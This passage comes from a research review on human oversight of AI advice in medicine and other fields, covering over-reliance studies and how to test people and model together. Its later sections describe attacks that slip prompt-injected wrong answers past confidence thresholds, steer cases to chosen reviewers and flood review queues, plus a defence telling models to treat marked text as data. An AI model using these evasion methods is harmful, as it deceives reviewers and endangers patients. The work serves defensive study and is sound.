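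The guarantee applies to an average over time, so the errors could still fall mostly on one group of patients. The system can also meet its target by listing more answers. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, a set containing both answers leaves the decision to the radiologist. The updates also require the right answer after every case, but a hospital may learn it weeks later or never.

A hospital can get some of this feedback by checking a random sample of the films the model keeps. In the example with the new scanner, the error rate on those films rises from 2% to 22.5%, so a sample of 50 would typically contain one error before the change and about 11 after. The check has to be more reliable than one ordinary reading, because a radiologist who is wrong 20% of the time would often disagree with the model even when the model was right.

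## Testing people and model together on cases where the model fails

To find out what radiologists do when a model gives them a wrong answer, a hospital has to test them and the model together, on cases that include the model's failures. If it measures their errors separately, it can work out how often the errors coincide, but not how seeing the model's answer affects the radiologists.

### Recording what the advice changed

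For each case, the tester should record the person's first answer, the model's answer and the person's final answer. Suppose the model misses a pneumonia and the radiologist's final report misses it too. The radiologist may have already missed it before seeing the model's answer, or may have spotted it and then changed their mind. The final answers are the same either way, and both count as over-reliance, but the advice caused the error, and hiding it would have helped, only if the radiologist had first spotted the pneumonia.

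Asking people to answer before they see the model's advice may change how they use it, and people sometimes correct a mistake just because they get a second look. The tester can instead have each person read the same cases twice, some weeks apart, once with the model and once without, or compare separate groups. Both designs make it harder to be sure that the advice changed any particular diagnosis, partly because people don't always give the same answer twice, even without the model.

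The test also needs enough cases where the model fails, and an ordinary sample contains few. Testers can collect real failures, for example from a new scanner, or take ordinary cases and replace the model's advice with wrong advice. The second method produces as many failures as they want, but these may fall on cases that people find easy, whereas real models often fail on cases that people also find hard.

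People's use of a model also changes with experience. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with this. They distinguish the effects of seeing advice for the first time, being used to it, and losing it. To estimate all three, they propose giving some people the advice throughout, giving others none, and having the rest start or stop receiving it at staggered times. The model can still run on cases where people don't see its answer, so the tester knows what the advice would have been.

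### Early advice in flight planning

Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, questioned the idea that keeping a person involved protects against the failures of a brittle computer system. They tested 27 airline dispatchers and 30 pilots with three designs of a flight-planning tool. The tool had not learned from data, and was brittle because it treated weather forecasts as certain. The experiment is therefore evidence about how people respond to failing advice, regardless of the kind of system that produces it.

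*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994), an earlier paper by the same researchers, describes the pilots' sessions. Each pilot had to steer flights around storms using one of the three designs. In the first, the pilot sketched routes on a map and the computer filled in details such as fuel and arrival time. In the second, the pilot could also ask the computer for the shortest route within chosen limits on turbulence and rain. In the third, the computer also suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem.

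On a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the automatically suggested route ran between two severe thunderstorms that could have merged. Ten pilots used each design. The route was chosen by one of the pilots who could only sketch routes, three of those who could ask for suggestions, and four of those who got one automatically. With groups this small, the difference between one and four could easily be luck. But after also testing dispatchers, Smith and colleagues concluded that an early recommendation can strongly influence a person towards a poor decision.

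Nine of the ten pilots who got automatic suggestions worked out more than one kind of route in detail, so they were not simply doing as the computer suggested. Several of them looked at a western alternative, rejected it because of moderate turbulence towards the end, and fell back on the computer's route without giving much thought to the uncertain weather around it. One said afterwards that he would actually prefer the western route. The suggestion seems to have affected which routes the pilots compared and how closely they examined each.

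The computer's suggestions also prevented mistakes. In another case, pilots could pass a storm to the north or south, and the southern route had headwinds that were easy to overlook. Four of the ten pilots who could only sketch routes went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Of the 20 who could get suggestions, 19 went north. So whether early suggestions are worth having depends on how often the computer faces cases it handles badly.

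### A smaller shortfall on unfamiliar cases

In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) ran a much larger experiment with learned models and a deliberate distribution shift. They used three datasets, with 1,296 online workers for each. The ICPSR task was to predict whether a defendant released before trial would break the terms of release. The COMPAS task was to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and the BIOS task was to guess a person's profession from a short biography.

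The researchers trained the models only on defendants aged at least 25 or 26, and on biographies of at least 281 characters. Each participant then judged ten cases like those and ten unfamiliar ones (younger defendants or shorter biographies). The table gives the accuracy of unassisted people and of the model alone on the same cases.

| Dataset | People, familiar cases | Model, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases | Model, unfamiliar cases |
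|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICPSR | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| COMPAS | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| BIOS | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

On familiar cases, people with the model's help did worse than the model alone on all three datasets. On unfamiliar cases, the gap was smaller. It nearly disappeared for predictions about defendants, where some groups of participants did slightly better than the model, though never by a statistically significant amount. For biographies, people with help still did clearly worse than the model.

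The table suggests that people catch up with the model when conditions change because its accuracy falls more than theirs. On ICPSR, people who did not see the model's predictions went from 7.5 points behind it to 0.9 points ahead, as their accuracy fell by five points and the model's by more than 13. For both sets of defendants, people who saw the predictions were not significantly more accurate than those who didn't. Seeing the predictions clearly improved accuracy only on the biographies.

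Liu and colleagues also examined when people agreed with the model. On ICPSR, they agreed with its wrong predictions less often on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones. The guesses of participants who had never seen a prediction also matched the wrong predictions less often, so at least part of the drop must have come from people and the model making different mistakes on younger defendants, rather than from people noticing the model's mistakes. COMPAS showed a similar drop in only some of the groups. On BIOS, agreement with wrong predictions mostly stayed the same, while agreement with right ones rose. The researchers suggest that a short biography left people less sure of their own guess, so they were less likely to overrule a model that was right.

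These participants were not judges, and their predictions about the defendants were only about five to ten percentage points more accurate than a coin toss. They had little knowledge they could use to correct the models. The researchers had also chosen the age and length limits to make the models' accuracy drop as much as possible. A radiologist who reads films well might do more to correct a failing model's mistakes.

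### Doctors with a failing model

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) made the model fail while people with medical training were using it. The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 doctors in training and 11 experienced doctors. Each listened to 40 recordings of heart sounds and classified every one as normal or abnormal, with advice from what they understood to be an AI system with 96% accuracy.

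In fact the researchers had edited the advice. It was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten. Half the participants saw the advice before they answered. The other half answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer.

Participants' average accuracy with the model's advice fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. The model's own accuracy fell by 90 points and the participants' by 23.1, so about 26% of the model's drop was passed on to them. Allowing for variation between participants, the true share is probably between 17% and 34%.

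Schlicker and colleagues compare these results with the model alone and with unaided people. In the first block, the participants did worse than the model alone, which was right 90% of the time. In the other three blocks, they beat the model but did worse than people did unaided. Unaided accuracy, which the researchers could measure only in the group that answered first, did not change significantly across the four blocks. The participants' accuracy fell by a quarter as much as the model's, a decline they would have avoided by ignoring the advice.

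After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed. Average trust in the system fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, even though its last ten answers were all wrong. People's confidence in their own final answers fell by about as much. In the group that answered before seeing the advice on each recording, confidence in those first answers also fell, although their accuracy held up. The researchers tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led participants to doubt themselves instead of the system.

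The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness or practice could have affected the results, although the stable unaided accuracy makes a large effect unlikely. Participants also saw a visual display of each heart sound, and in the last block the researchers deliberately took the sound and the picture from different recordings, as an extra sign that something was wrong. The researchers therefore cannot tell how much of the low score in that block came from the wrong advice and how much from the mismatch. The people who answered before seeing any advice faced the same mismatch and did about as well as in earlier blocks, so it probably did not make the sounds much harder to classify, but it may have made people less sure of themselves and readier to follow the advice.

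The decline was also unusually fast and extreme. A real distribution shift rarely makes a model wrong every time. Doctors in a clinic would also see the patient and other test results, but they would be busier and might have had months of good advice from the model beforehand.

### Good averages

Two other studies from 2026 look much more encouraging. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They then saw a language model's answer, with passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 mistakes and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

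Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, had eight pathologists diagnose 658 lung cases twice, four weeks apart, with and without a model's help. Accuracy was 83.2% without help and 91.7% with it. A pathologist went from the right diagnosis to the model's wrong one in only 12 of the 5,264 pairs of readings (0.2%).

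Both papers report enough detail to work out how the model would have performed alone and how people responded when it was right and when it was wrong.

| | Dermatology questions | Lung pathology |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided person | 70.8% | 83.2% |
| Model alone | 87.5% | 97.7% |
| Combined system | 82.6% | 91.7% |
| Share of the model's errors that people avoided | 34% | 22% |
| Share of the model's right answers that people got wrong | 10% | 7% |

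Both groups did much better with the model than without it, but they would have done better still by always following it. They were also not very good at catching its errors. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that harm was rare in the lung trial mainly because the model was seldom wrong. All eight pathologists read every case, so the model's 15 wrong answers appeared in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings. In 93 of those 120, the final diagnosis matched the model's wrong answer.

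In 81 of those 93 errors, the pathologist had also been wrong without the model's help, so the model did not cause most of them. That leaves at most 39 of the 120 readings in which the pathologist had been right alone. In 12 of these, or at least 31%, the pathologist switched from the right diagnosis to the model's wrong one. Similarly, the physicians answering dermatology questions started with the right answer 48 times when the model was wrong, and abandoned it 17 times, or 35%.

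Neither study changed the conditions on purpose, but the formula for the combined error rate gives an idea of what a shift might do. If the two rates at the bottom of the table and the accuracy of unaided people stayed the same, the pathologists would do better without the model once its error rate exceeded about 14%, compared with 2.3% in the trial. For the dermatology questions, the threshold would be about 34%, compared with 12.5%. The pathology estimate depends heavily on those 15 cases, so a hospital should not treat 14% as a safety limit.

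### Why the figures conflict

Published rates of over-reliance range from near zero to nearly 100%, partly because researchers count different things. The lung trial alone could provide three rates. Pathologists gave the model's wrong answer as their final answer in 77.5% of the readings where the model was wrong. They switched to it from a right answer in 10% of those readings, or 0.2% of all readings. A hospital that wants to know what happens when the model fails needs the 77.5% and 10% figures, because the 0.2% figure depends mostly on how often the model failed during the trial.

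Automation bias, the usual term for uncritical acceptance of a machine's advice, has equally varied definitions. Another pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), found a rate of about 7% for automation bias "in its purest form", meaning errors that would have been unlikely without the system. Time pressure seemed to make these errors worse but not more frequent, though there may have been too few to tell whether their frequency changed.

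How researchers produce the failures also matters. In the heart-sound experiment, they matched the blocks for difficulty and then edited the advice, so many of the wrong suggestions were about sounds participants could classify correctly. People avoided 58% of the errors in the last block. In the lung trial, the errors were the model's own and mostly concerned cases the pathologists also got wrong, and people avoided only 22%. Edited advice is good for studying how people respond to a wrong suggestion, but the model's own failures are better for predicting how many errors will get through at a particular hospital.

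People may trust a system more after it has given them good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Even very experienced radiologists rated only 45.5% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82.3% when it was right. Accuracy among inexperienced radiologists fell further, from 79.7% to 19.8%.

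The people and the task also differ between studies. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a group of mostly nurses accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they reported trusting these less than the correct ones. Reported trust is evidently a poor guide to whether people follow a recommendation. The paper contrasts this result with a study of 223 dermatologists, who mostly relied on their own judgement rather than AI advice. The dermatologists were classifying images in their own field, while the first group was judging short written cases.

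### Answering before seeing the advice

If early advice affects how people think about a case, having them answer before they see the advice seems sensible. The flight-planning experiment somewhat supports this, since the pilots who had to sketch their own routes chose the computer's poor route least often. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a benefit in a randomised experiment with trainee teachers, who had to choose teaching plans and the reasons for them.

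In the heart-sound experiment, answering before seeing the advice did not help. In the last block, people who answered first ended up with an accuracy of 52.1%, against 64.6% for those who saw the advice from the start. The difference between the groups varied significantly over the four blocks, but the 12.5-point gap in the last one is uncertain by about 14 points either way, which is too uncertain to conclude that answering first does harm.

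One possible reason for the disagreement is that advice could shape people's thinking more in some tasks than in others. A pilot has many routes to consider and a lot of weather data to look up, and a teacher has to decide which features of a classroom matter. Seeing a suggestion first can narrow that search. Someone classifying a heart sound as normal or abnormal has less to search. Answering before seeing the advice ensures that people form their own opinion, but they can still abandon it if they trust the machine more than themselves.

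When the AI's advice is usually good, it may also not matter much whether people see it before or after forming their own judgement. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which doctors used AI for either a first or a second opinion. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but the doctors working with AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone.

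### Explanations and citations

An explanation of a model's prediction could help people see where the model went wrong. Liu and colleagues tested two kinds. The simpler one highlighted the features that had influenced the prediction. The interactive one also let participants change a defendant's age or delete words from a biography and see how the prediction changed. The interactive version did not improve accuracy or make people less likely to accept wrong predictions. On the two sets of defendants, people still found it more useful than the simpler one. They also paid more attention to characteristics such as age or race, so the tool may have reinforced their existing biases.

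Bokov and colleagues mention another randomised study, in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Explanations can make even wrong advice more convincing. Chanda and colleagues cite research in which heatmaps on medical images led radiologists to accept both correct and incorrect diagnoses more quickly.

Citations should be more useful, because a doctor can check the source. In the dermatology experiment, physicians had to rate whether each cited passage contained enough information to support the model's answer before deciding whether to change their own. Their decisions differed sharply between passages they rated sufficient and those they rated insufficient.

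| | No citation seemed to support the answer | At least one did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: changed to the right answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) |
| Physician right, model wrong: kept the right answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |

The physicians' resistance to wrong advice dropped from 92% to 34.8% when a citation seemed to support it. None of the cited passages could have shown that a wrong answer was correct. Chanda and colleagues think many were on the right topic, such as the right disease or drug, but lacked the evidence needed to settle the question.

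Apparent support from citations was a useful sign that an answer was correct. The model answered correctly on 92.9% of the questions where most raters thought that at least one citation supported its answer, compared with 65.8% of the others. In these cases, physicians corrected 93 mistakes and lost only 15 right answers. But the sign fails in the cases where the physician is the last safeguard. If a shift made wrong answers with apparent support about six times as common, and nothing else changed, the losses would cancel the gains.

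This comparison does not prove that citations made the physicians defer to the model. They rated the passages after seeing the model's answer, so those who already found the answer plausible may have rated its sources more generously. The second row also rests on only 48 decisions, and nobody saw the advice without citations. Chanda and colleagues suggest an experiment that would settle the question. It would pair right and wrong answers with passages that support them, passages that are only on the same topic, or no passages at all.

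### Training and warnings

Training people to understand AI does not reliably solve the problem either. Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which a language model's flawed suggestions made doctors less accurate, even though the doctors had been trained in AI literacy. Doctors without that training might have done worse. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, practicing on five or six examples, each followed by the correct answer, did not significantly improve people's predictions about defendants.

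A simple warning may have some effect. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified grids of dark and light cells, and a simulated AI system gave wrong recommendations on one type of grid. In the first phase, people working without the system misclassified only 4% of those grids. People with its help misclassified 35%, or 32% if they had been warned that it could make mistakes. In the second phase, the error rate was 24% without the warning and 15% with it, compared with 6% for people who had never had the system's help. The task was so easy that nearly all the errors made with the system's help must have come from its advice, and in the first phase most of them occurred even with the warning.

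People learn from general warnings that a model can be wrong, but not when. The physicians in the dermatology experiment never learned which of the model's answers were wrong, so they could not find out what its mistakes looked like. A hospital could instead show its radiologists real examples of its own model's failures, along with the right answers. To find out whether this works, it should leave some kinds of failure out of the radiologists' training and use them only in the test. The radiologists may learn to recognise the failures they have seen but still accept the model's wrong answers on images from a new scanner, and a test that used only familiar failures would not reveal this.

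## Testing for attacks that work through people or the handover

In the experiments described so far, people worked with a model that failed by accident or that researchers made to fail. An attacker who knows that people are involved can target more than the model's answer. The clinic that earns more from pneumonia could alter a film so that the deferral rule sends it to a poor reader, or make so many films look uncertain that the radiologists have to rush. If it could influence what the radiologists see on their screens, it could also destroy their trust in a good model or give them a convincing explanation for a wrong diagnosis.

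Researchers have hardly studied such attacks. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, searched a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples from 2021 to 2025 and found nine that dealt with human factors in any depth. Four were about trust in AI, and none was about the effect on people's decisions. Fan and colleagues narrowed the list with keywords and an automatic comparison of abstracts before checking papers by hand, so they may have missed some. The list probably also leaves out other kinds of attack, because it was compiled from papers on adversarial examples.

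### Sending a case to the wrong decision-maker

Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, attacked only the deferral rule. In the systems they studied, the model and the experts are fixed before developers train the rule. For every case, the rule gives each of them a score, and the case goes to whoever scores highest. Because the rule takes the same image as input that a classifier would, a small alteration to the image can change who gets the case. The attack sends the case to one who is likely to get it wrong, without making the model or the experts any less accurate.

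Number the decision-makers from 0, the model, to $J$, the last expert. Let $c_j$ be 1 if decision-maker $j$ would get the case wrong and 0 otherwise, and let

$$\tau_j=\sum_{i\neq j}c_i$$

be the number of others who would get it wrong. Finally, let $\Phi(r,x',j)$ be a loss that is small when the rule $r$ sends the altered input $x'$ to $j$. In what Montreuil and colleagues call an untargeted attack, the attacker searches among the permitted alterations for the one that maximises

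$$\sum_{j=0}^{J}\tau_j\,\Phi(r,x',j)$$

Suppose there is only one expert, and the expert would be right and the model wrong. Then $\tau_0=0$ and $\tau_1=1$, so the sum is $\Phi(r,x',1)$, and maximising it drives the case away from the expert.

In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a decision-maker $t$ and minimises

$$\tau_t\,\Phi(r,x',t)$$

Since $\tau_t$ does not depend on the alteration, this amounts to raising $t$'s score above everyone else's. Montreuil and colleagues suggest a motive. If a specialist earns a fee for each case, a partner outside the hospital could steer extra cases to that specialist. The scheme would make money even if every diagnosis was right, so a test that counted only wrong diagnoses would not detect it.

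The main experiment tested a model and three simulated experts, one of them very weak, on CIFAR-100. The attacks stayed within the usual limit of 8/255.

| Attack | Accuracy with an ordinary rule | Accuracy with a defended rule | Target's accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 67.0% | |
| Untargeted | 17.2% | 49.8% | |
| Towards the model | 61.1% | 64.8% | 61.0% |
| Towards the first expert | 54.4% | 62.4% | 53.9% |
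| Towards the second expert | 45.4% | 62.1% | 45.1% |
| Towards the weak expert | 13.4% | 64.8% | 5.8% |

With the ordinary rule, accuracy under most targeted attacks was almost the same as the target's own, so nearly every photograph must have gone to the target. Without an attack, the combined system was almost 12 percentage points more accurate than the model alone. Under the untargeted attack, it was 44 points less accurate.

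That comparison makes the model look better than it would in practice, because the researchers used its answers to the original photographs. A deployed model would receive the altered ones too, and alterations of this size can make an undefended model give wrong answers without any attack on the rule. Attacking the rule is therefore most useful to someone who faces a well-defended model or who cares about which person decides.

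The defence adds a penalty when developers train the rule. For each decision-maker, the training procedure searches for the alteration that most changes that decision-maker's lead over the others, and the penalty grows with that change in lead. The defended rule resisted targeted attacks well, but the system still did worse than the model alone under the untargeted attack. The defended rule also lost 5.8 points on unaltered photographs, so it makes fewer mistakes overall only if untargeted attacks affect more than about 15% of cases.

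The defence reduced performance much less on two other tasks. In object detection, an untargeted attack cut the system's score from 44.4 to 9.7 with an ordinary rule, but only from 43.9 to 39.0 with the defended one. In house-price prediction, the typical error rose from 0.17 to as much as 0.41 without the defence and to 0.18 with it. All these figures come from a standard attack, so one designed for this defence might do more damage.

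No people took part in the experiments. The simulated experts in the main experiment were right 94% of the time on their own categories and guessed at random on the rest. A real radiologist who received a film from outside their field might notice and pass it on, which would reduce the damage from an attack.

The organisation that runs a deferral rule can abuse it too. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) proves that an institution can lower a model's confidence on chosen cases without losing accuracy elsewhere. A lender could use this to avoid deciding certain people's applications while appearing cautious. The proposed defence looks for a mismatch between confidence and accuracy. If a model reports 60% confidence for 100 such applicants but is right about 95 of them, its reported confidence is too low. This mismatch justifies an investigation but doesn't prove abuse, since a model can also be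 underconfident by accident.

### Getting past the handover

Other attackers want to keep the case from reaching a person. If a confidence threshold controls the handover, they need the model to give a wrong answer with confidence above that threshold.

In *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted text in news articles to make language models file them under the wrong topic. The resulting wrong answers usually had lower confidence scores than normal answers, and the scores separated the two with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.93. But a threshold set to send only about 5% of ordinary articles to a reviewer missed between 36% and 73% of the wrong answers that a simple attack caused on three language models. When the attack also aimed to raise the model's confidence, the threshold missed 95% to 100%.

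This limits what even an excellent reviewer can do. Let $a$ be the share of attacks that make the model give the attacker's answer, $h$ the share of those answers that the rule hands over, and $c$ the share of those that the reviewer corrects. The attacker succeeds in a share

$$a(1-hc)$$

of attempts. In one of Yao and colleagues' tests of the simple attack, $a$ was 60% and $h$ was 33%. A reviewer who corrected every error ($c=1$) would still leave the attacker with a 40% success rate. With the stronger attack, $a$ was 99%, $h$ was below 1%, and the success rate would be 98%.

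Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Same Attack, Different Judge*. They tested JEV, a system that answers preset questions with probabilities, on harmful requests to a chatbot. Of the 79 requests JEV had flagged, one attack got 7 past it, but JEV's confidence was low on all seven, so a confidence threshold would have sent them to a reviewer. But seven cases are very few. Even if a third of such requests got through with high confidence, a sample of seven would include none of them about 6% of the time.

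### Using up the reviewers' attention

An attacker can also do harm by sending people too many cases. Tag, van Berkel and colleagues (2023), in *DDoD*, call this a dual denial of decision attack, because it can exhaust both computers and people. They took the idea from sponge attacks, which feed a model inputs that take as long as possible to process. One such attack increased the response time of Microsoft's translation service from a millisecond to six seconds. In the human version, the attacker leaves the model's answer unchanged but lowers the model's confidence until the system refers the case to a person.

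Tag and colleagues cite research showing that people's performance declines significantly on demanding tasks that last 30 to 60 minutes. They imagine border officers facing a crowd of passengers whom the automatic gates would normally let through, and an emergency loan programme in which urgent applications wait behind ones that an attacker has made look doubtful. They report no experiment, and they list the vulnerability of human-AI teams to such attacks as an open question.

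If the model normally decides most cases, an attacker can add a lot to the human workload by altering a small share of them. In the earlier example with a 90% threshold, the rule handed over 200 of 1,000 films. An attacker who made the model uncertain about 80 of the other 800 would increase the radiologist's work by 40%. Much of the harm would fall on patients with unaltered films, because their radiologist would be tired or late. The altered films might get a more careful reading than usual. Robust accuracy would not reveal this problem because it covers only the attacked cases, so testers should also measure errors and delays on the unaltered films.

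*JevBreak* (Birur, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that a model can resist an attack in the usual sense and still create a lot of work for its reviewers. It tested attacks on seven models that choose from a fixed list of answers and report a probability for each. The attacks forced the wrong answer the attacker had chosen in 32% to 99% of attempts, depending on the model. When attacks on confident decisions failed, they still pushed 66% to 91% of those decisions below the confidence threshold that triggers review. The study did not include any reviewers, so how well they would have coped is unknown.

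The reviewers may also be busy before an attack begins. In Li and colleagues' tests, JEV flagged 27% of harmless requests when there was no attack. Li and colleagues name filling the review queue as a possible goal for an attacker but did little to pursue it.

### Making a wrong answer convincing

A radiologist may look at a model's explanation as well as its answer, and an attacker can sometimes change one without the other. *Overcoming Adversarial Attacks for Human-in-the-Loop Applications* (2023) describes how saliency maps could be used to spot tampered images until attackers learned to alter the maps too. It also mentions a finding that researchers had barely studied how attacks affect users' trust.

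*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) studied this with written explanations. Each of 205 participants saw 40 exam-style questions with an AI system's answer and a short explanation. Ten answers were right. The other 30 were wrong, and a language model had written their explanations to make them sound plausible. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and gave their main reason.

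| | Average trust in wrong answers | Average trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Participant relied on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Participant relied on prior knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |

In the main result, shown in the first row, people who relied on the explanation trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones. They relied on it for about 65% of answers. But people who spotted an error were more likely to give their own knowledge as the reason, so the first row partly reflects a selection of cases in which nobody spotted one. The gap in trust across all answers is a fairer measure, and it was still small, at about 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. On the hardest questions, participants trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones.

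The study does not show how much of this trust came from the explanations, because every wrong answer came with one. It also measured trust by what people said, which is a poor guide to what they do. The participants were members of the public, and a specialist could know enough to belong in the second row of the table. Still, the result for medical questions is a concern for hospitals that expect their staff to notice wrong explanations.

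### Whether people limit an attack

The case for keeping people involved is that an attacker must both fool the model and get a person to accept its answer. Each obvious error makes that person less willing to accept the next answer, so an attack that is too frequent or too crude could fail.

Fan and colleagues explored this in their 2025 paper with a simulated person who makes ten decisions in a row. The person follows the model as long as their reliance on it, $t$, is at least 0.7, and otherwise decides alone. After each case,

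$$t_{\text{new}}=0.8\,t_{\text{old}}+0.2\,d$$

where $d$ is a score for how well the model seemed to do. If $t$ starts at 0.8 and a wrong answer scores 0.1, $t$ falls to 0.66 and the person stops following the model. If the next answer scores 0.9, $t$ rises to 0.71 and the person starts again.

In this simulation, the most harmful strategy attacked only two of the ten cases. With more attacks, the damage levelled off or fell, because the person had stopped relying on the model and further attacks had no effect. The damage was much greater when the person was less accurate or quicker to rely on the model.

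Part of the result comes from assuming that the person is right 90% of the time and the model 80%. Without an attack, someone who always followed the model would make 2 errors in ten cases on average. If a single attack forced an error on the first case and permanently ended that person's reliance on the model, the average would fall to 1.9, made up of the forced error and 0.9 expected errors in the other nine cases.

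When the model is better than the person, losing trust in it is itself harmful, so an attacker can aim to cause that loss even though it limits other attacks. In the lung trial, the model's help made pathologists 8.5 percentage points more accurate. If an attacker made them abandon the model after a few conspicuous errors, they would lose that gain on every later case, and the attacker would not have to fool the model again.

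Real people also seem to lose trust much more slowly than the simulated person. Participants in the heart-sound experiment trusted the system only slightly less after ten wrong pieces of advice in a row. In Fan and colleagues' 2026 study, trust in an answer differed by only about 0.01 points depending on whether the previous answer was right. Average trust fell from about 4.9 to 4.5 over the whole session, even though three quarters of the answers were wrong.

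Fan and colleagues found much lower trust, about 2 out of 7, after ten detected attacks in a row. But they counted any wrong answer with a rating of 1 to 3 as a detected attack. The longest runs probably came from participants who were suspicious of nearly everything, so the result is weak evidence that detecting attacks made people suspicious.

The argument that people limit attacks is most convincing when errors quickly become obvious. Fan and colleagues give the example of a driver whose car misreads an altered stop sign. The driver may not have looked at the sign, but will notice the car accelerating and can brake. A radiologist, however, may learn of a missed pneumonia weeks later or never, and can't become more cautious because of an error nobody has reported. People are also better at stopping attacks if they see the original case, have time to judge it, and could judge it well without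 the model.

The attacker has the advantage when cases are hard to check, when the model is usually better than the person, or when one success is enough. People offer little protection against a flood of uncertain cases, because such a flood works by taking up their time. Most of the hospital's films give neither side a clear advantage. A radiologist who sees the film and reads it well can block many crude attacks, but the evidence does not justify assuming they will notice a subtle one.

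### Defences for the combined system

Yao and colleagues tested a protection that takes little effort to add. They marked the beginning and end of each article and told the language models to treat everything between the marks as data, never as instructions. With these rules in the system message, which carries the developer's instructions, the stronger attack succeeded only 1% to 3% of the time on the three models. When the same rules came after the question instead, it succeeded 33% of the time on one model. A brief warning not to follow instructions in the article did not stop the attack on any of the three.

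Checking one system against a second helps only if the second makes different mistakes. When one language model had given the attacker's answer, another gave the same answer 99% to 100% of the time, while JEV did so only 10% to 12% of the time. Checking the language models against JEV caught most of the stronger attack's successes on two of them. On the third, JEV and the model disagreed about so many ordinary articles that the check would have sent too many to reviewers.

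A hospital can also have people check a random sample of the films that the model keeps. Altering a film cannot change its chance of being picked. If the hospital checks 5% and a clinic needs to get 20 altered films past the model, there is a 64% chance that the sample will include at least one of them. With 50 films, the chance is 92%. The radiologist must still spot the error, and somebody must then look at the clinic's other films.

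The hospital could choose at random among several qualified readers to stop anyone from steering cases to a particular specialist. This gives up some of the benefit of matching each film to the best reader, so it makes most sense when the readers are about equally good. When they are not, the hospital can at least watch for a sudden increase in one reader's share of the cases.

To defend against flooding, Tag and colleagues propose monitoring the reviewers' workload and stress as well as the load on the computers. They also suggest mixing in cases with known answers to show when reviewers are starting to make more mistakes. These cases take up reviewers' attention too, so there can't be many. A hospital could also limit how much of the queue one clinic's films can occupy, so that a flood would mainly delay the clinic that sent it. But an honest clinic with a new scanner could produce the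 same surge, and its patients should not have to wait longer for that reason. The hospital should find out why the model's confidence has dropped before it treats the clinic as an attacker.

Fan and colleagues propose checking every number and citation in an explanation against a source and marking those that the system cannot verify. They also suggest restricting explanations to fixed formats with explicit statements of uncertainty. They did not test any of these defences. The citation check would have to establish that the cited passage supports the diagnosis, not only that the source exists, because the misleading citations in the dermatology experiment came from real guidelines and a real textbook.

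A hospital should test whatever defences it chooses with its own radiologists, using old films so that no patient is at risk. The testers could mix a few altered films with many ordinary ones and give some radiologists the same set without the alterations. The testers should vary how often the altered films appear, since Fan and colleagues' simulation suggests that constant attacks may be easier to resist than occasional ones. They should report the final diagnoses on all the films, the number of extra handovers and the time each reading took, along with the accuracy of the model alone and of radiologists who never saw its answers.

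## Preparing for many failures at once and for change over time

A hospital can test its model and its radiologists thoroughly before they start working together and still have failures later. A new scanner may produce hundreds of films that are hard for the model on the same morning, when the radiologists only have time for a few dozen. Over months, the radiologists may get out of practice, and the hospital may retrain the model on diagnoses that the model itself influenced.

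### When hard cases arrive together

Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases an hour and hands 2% of them to people, or 20 an hour on average. If each case is hard or easy independently of the others, a staff that can review 30 an hour will receive more than that in only about one hour in 80, and will soon catch up.

Under a distribution shift, one cause makes many cases hard at once, so the cases are no longer independent. If the share handed over rises to 15%, 150 cases an hour need review and the staff fall behind by 120 an hour. After four hours, 480 cases are waiting, and a case joining the end of the queue will wait 16 hours. Once conditions return to normal, the staff can review only ten more cases an hour than they receive, so clearing the backlog takes another 48 hours.

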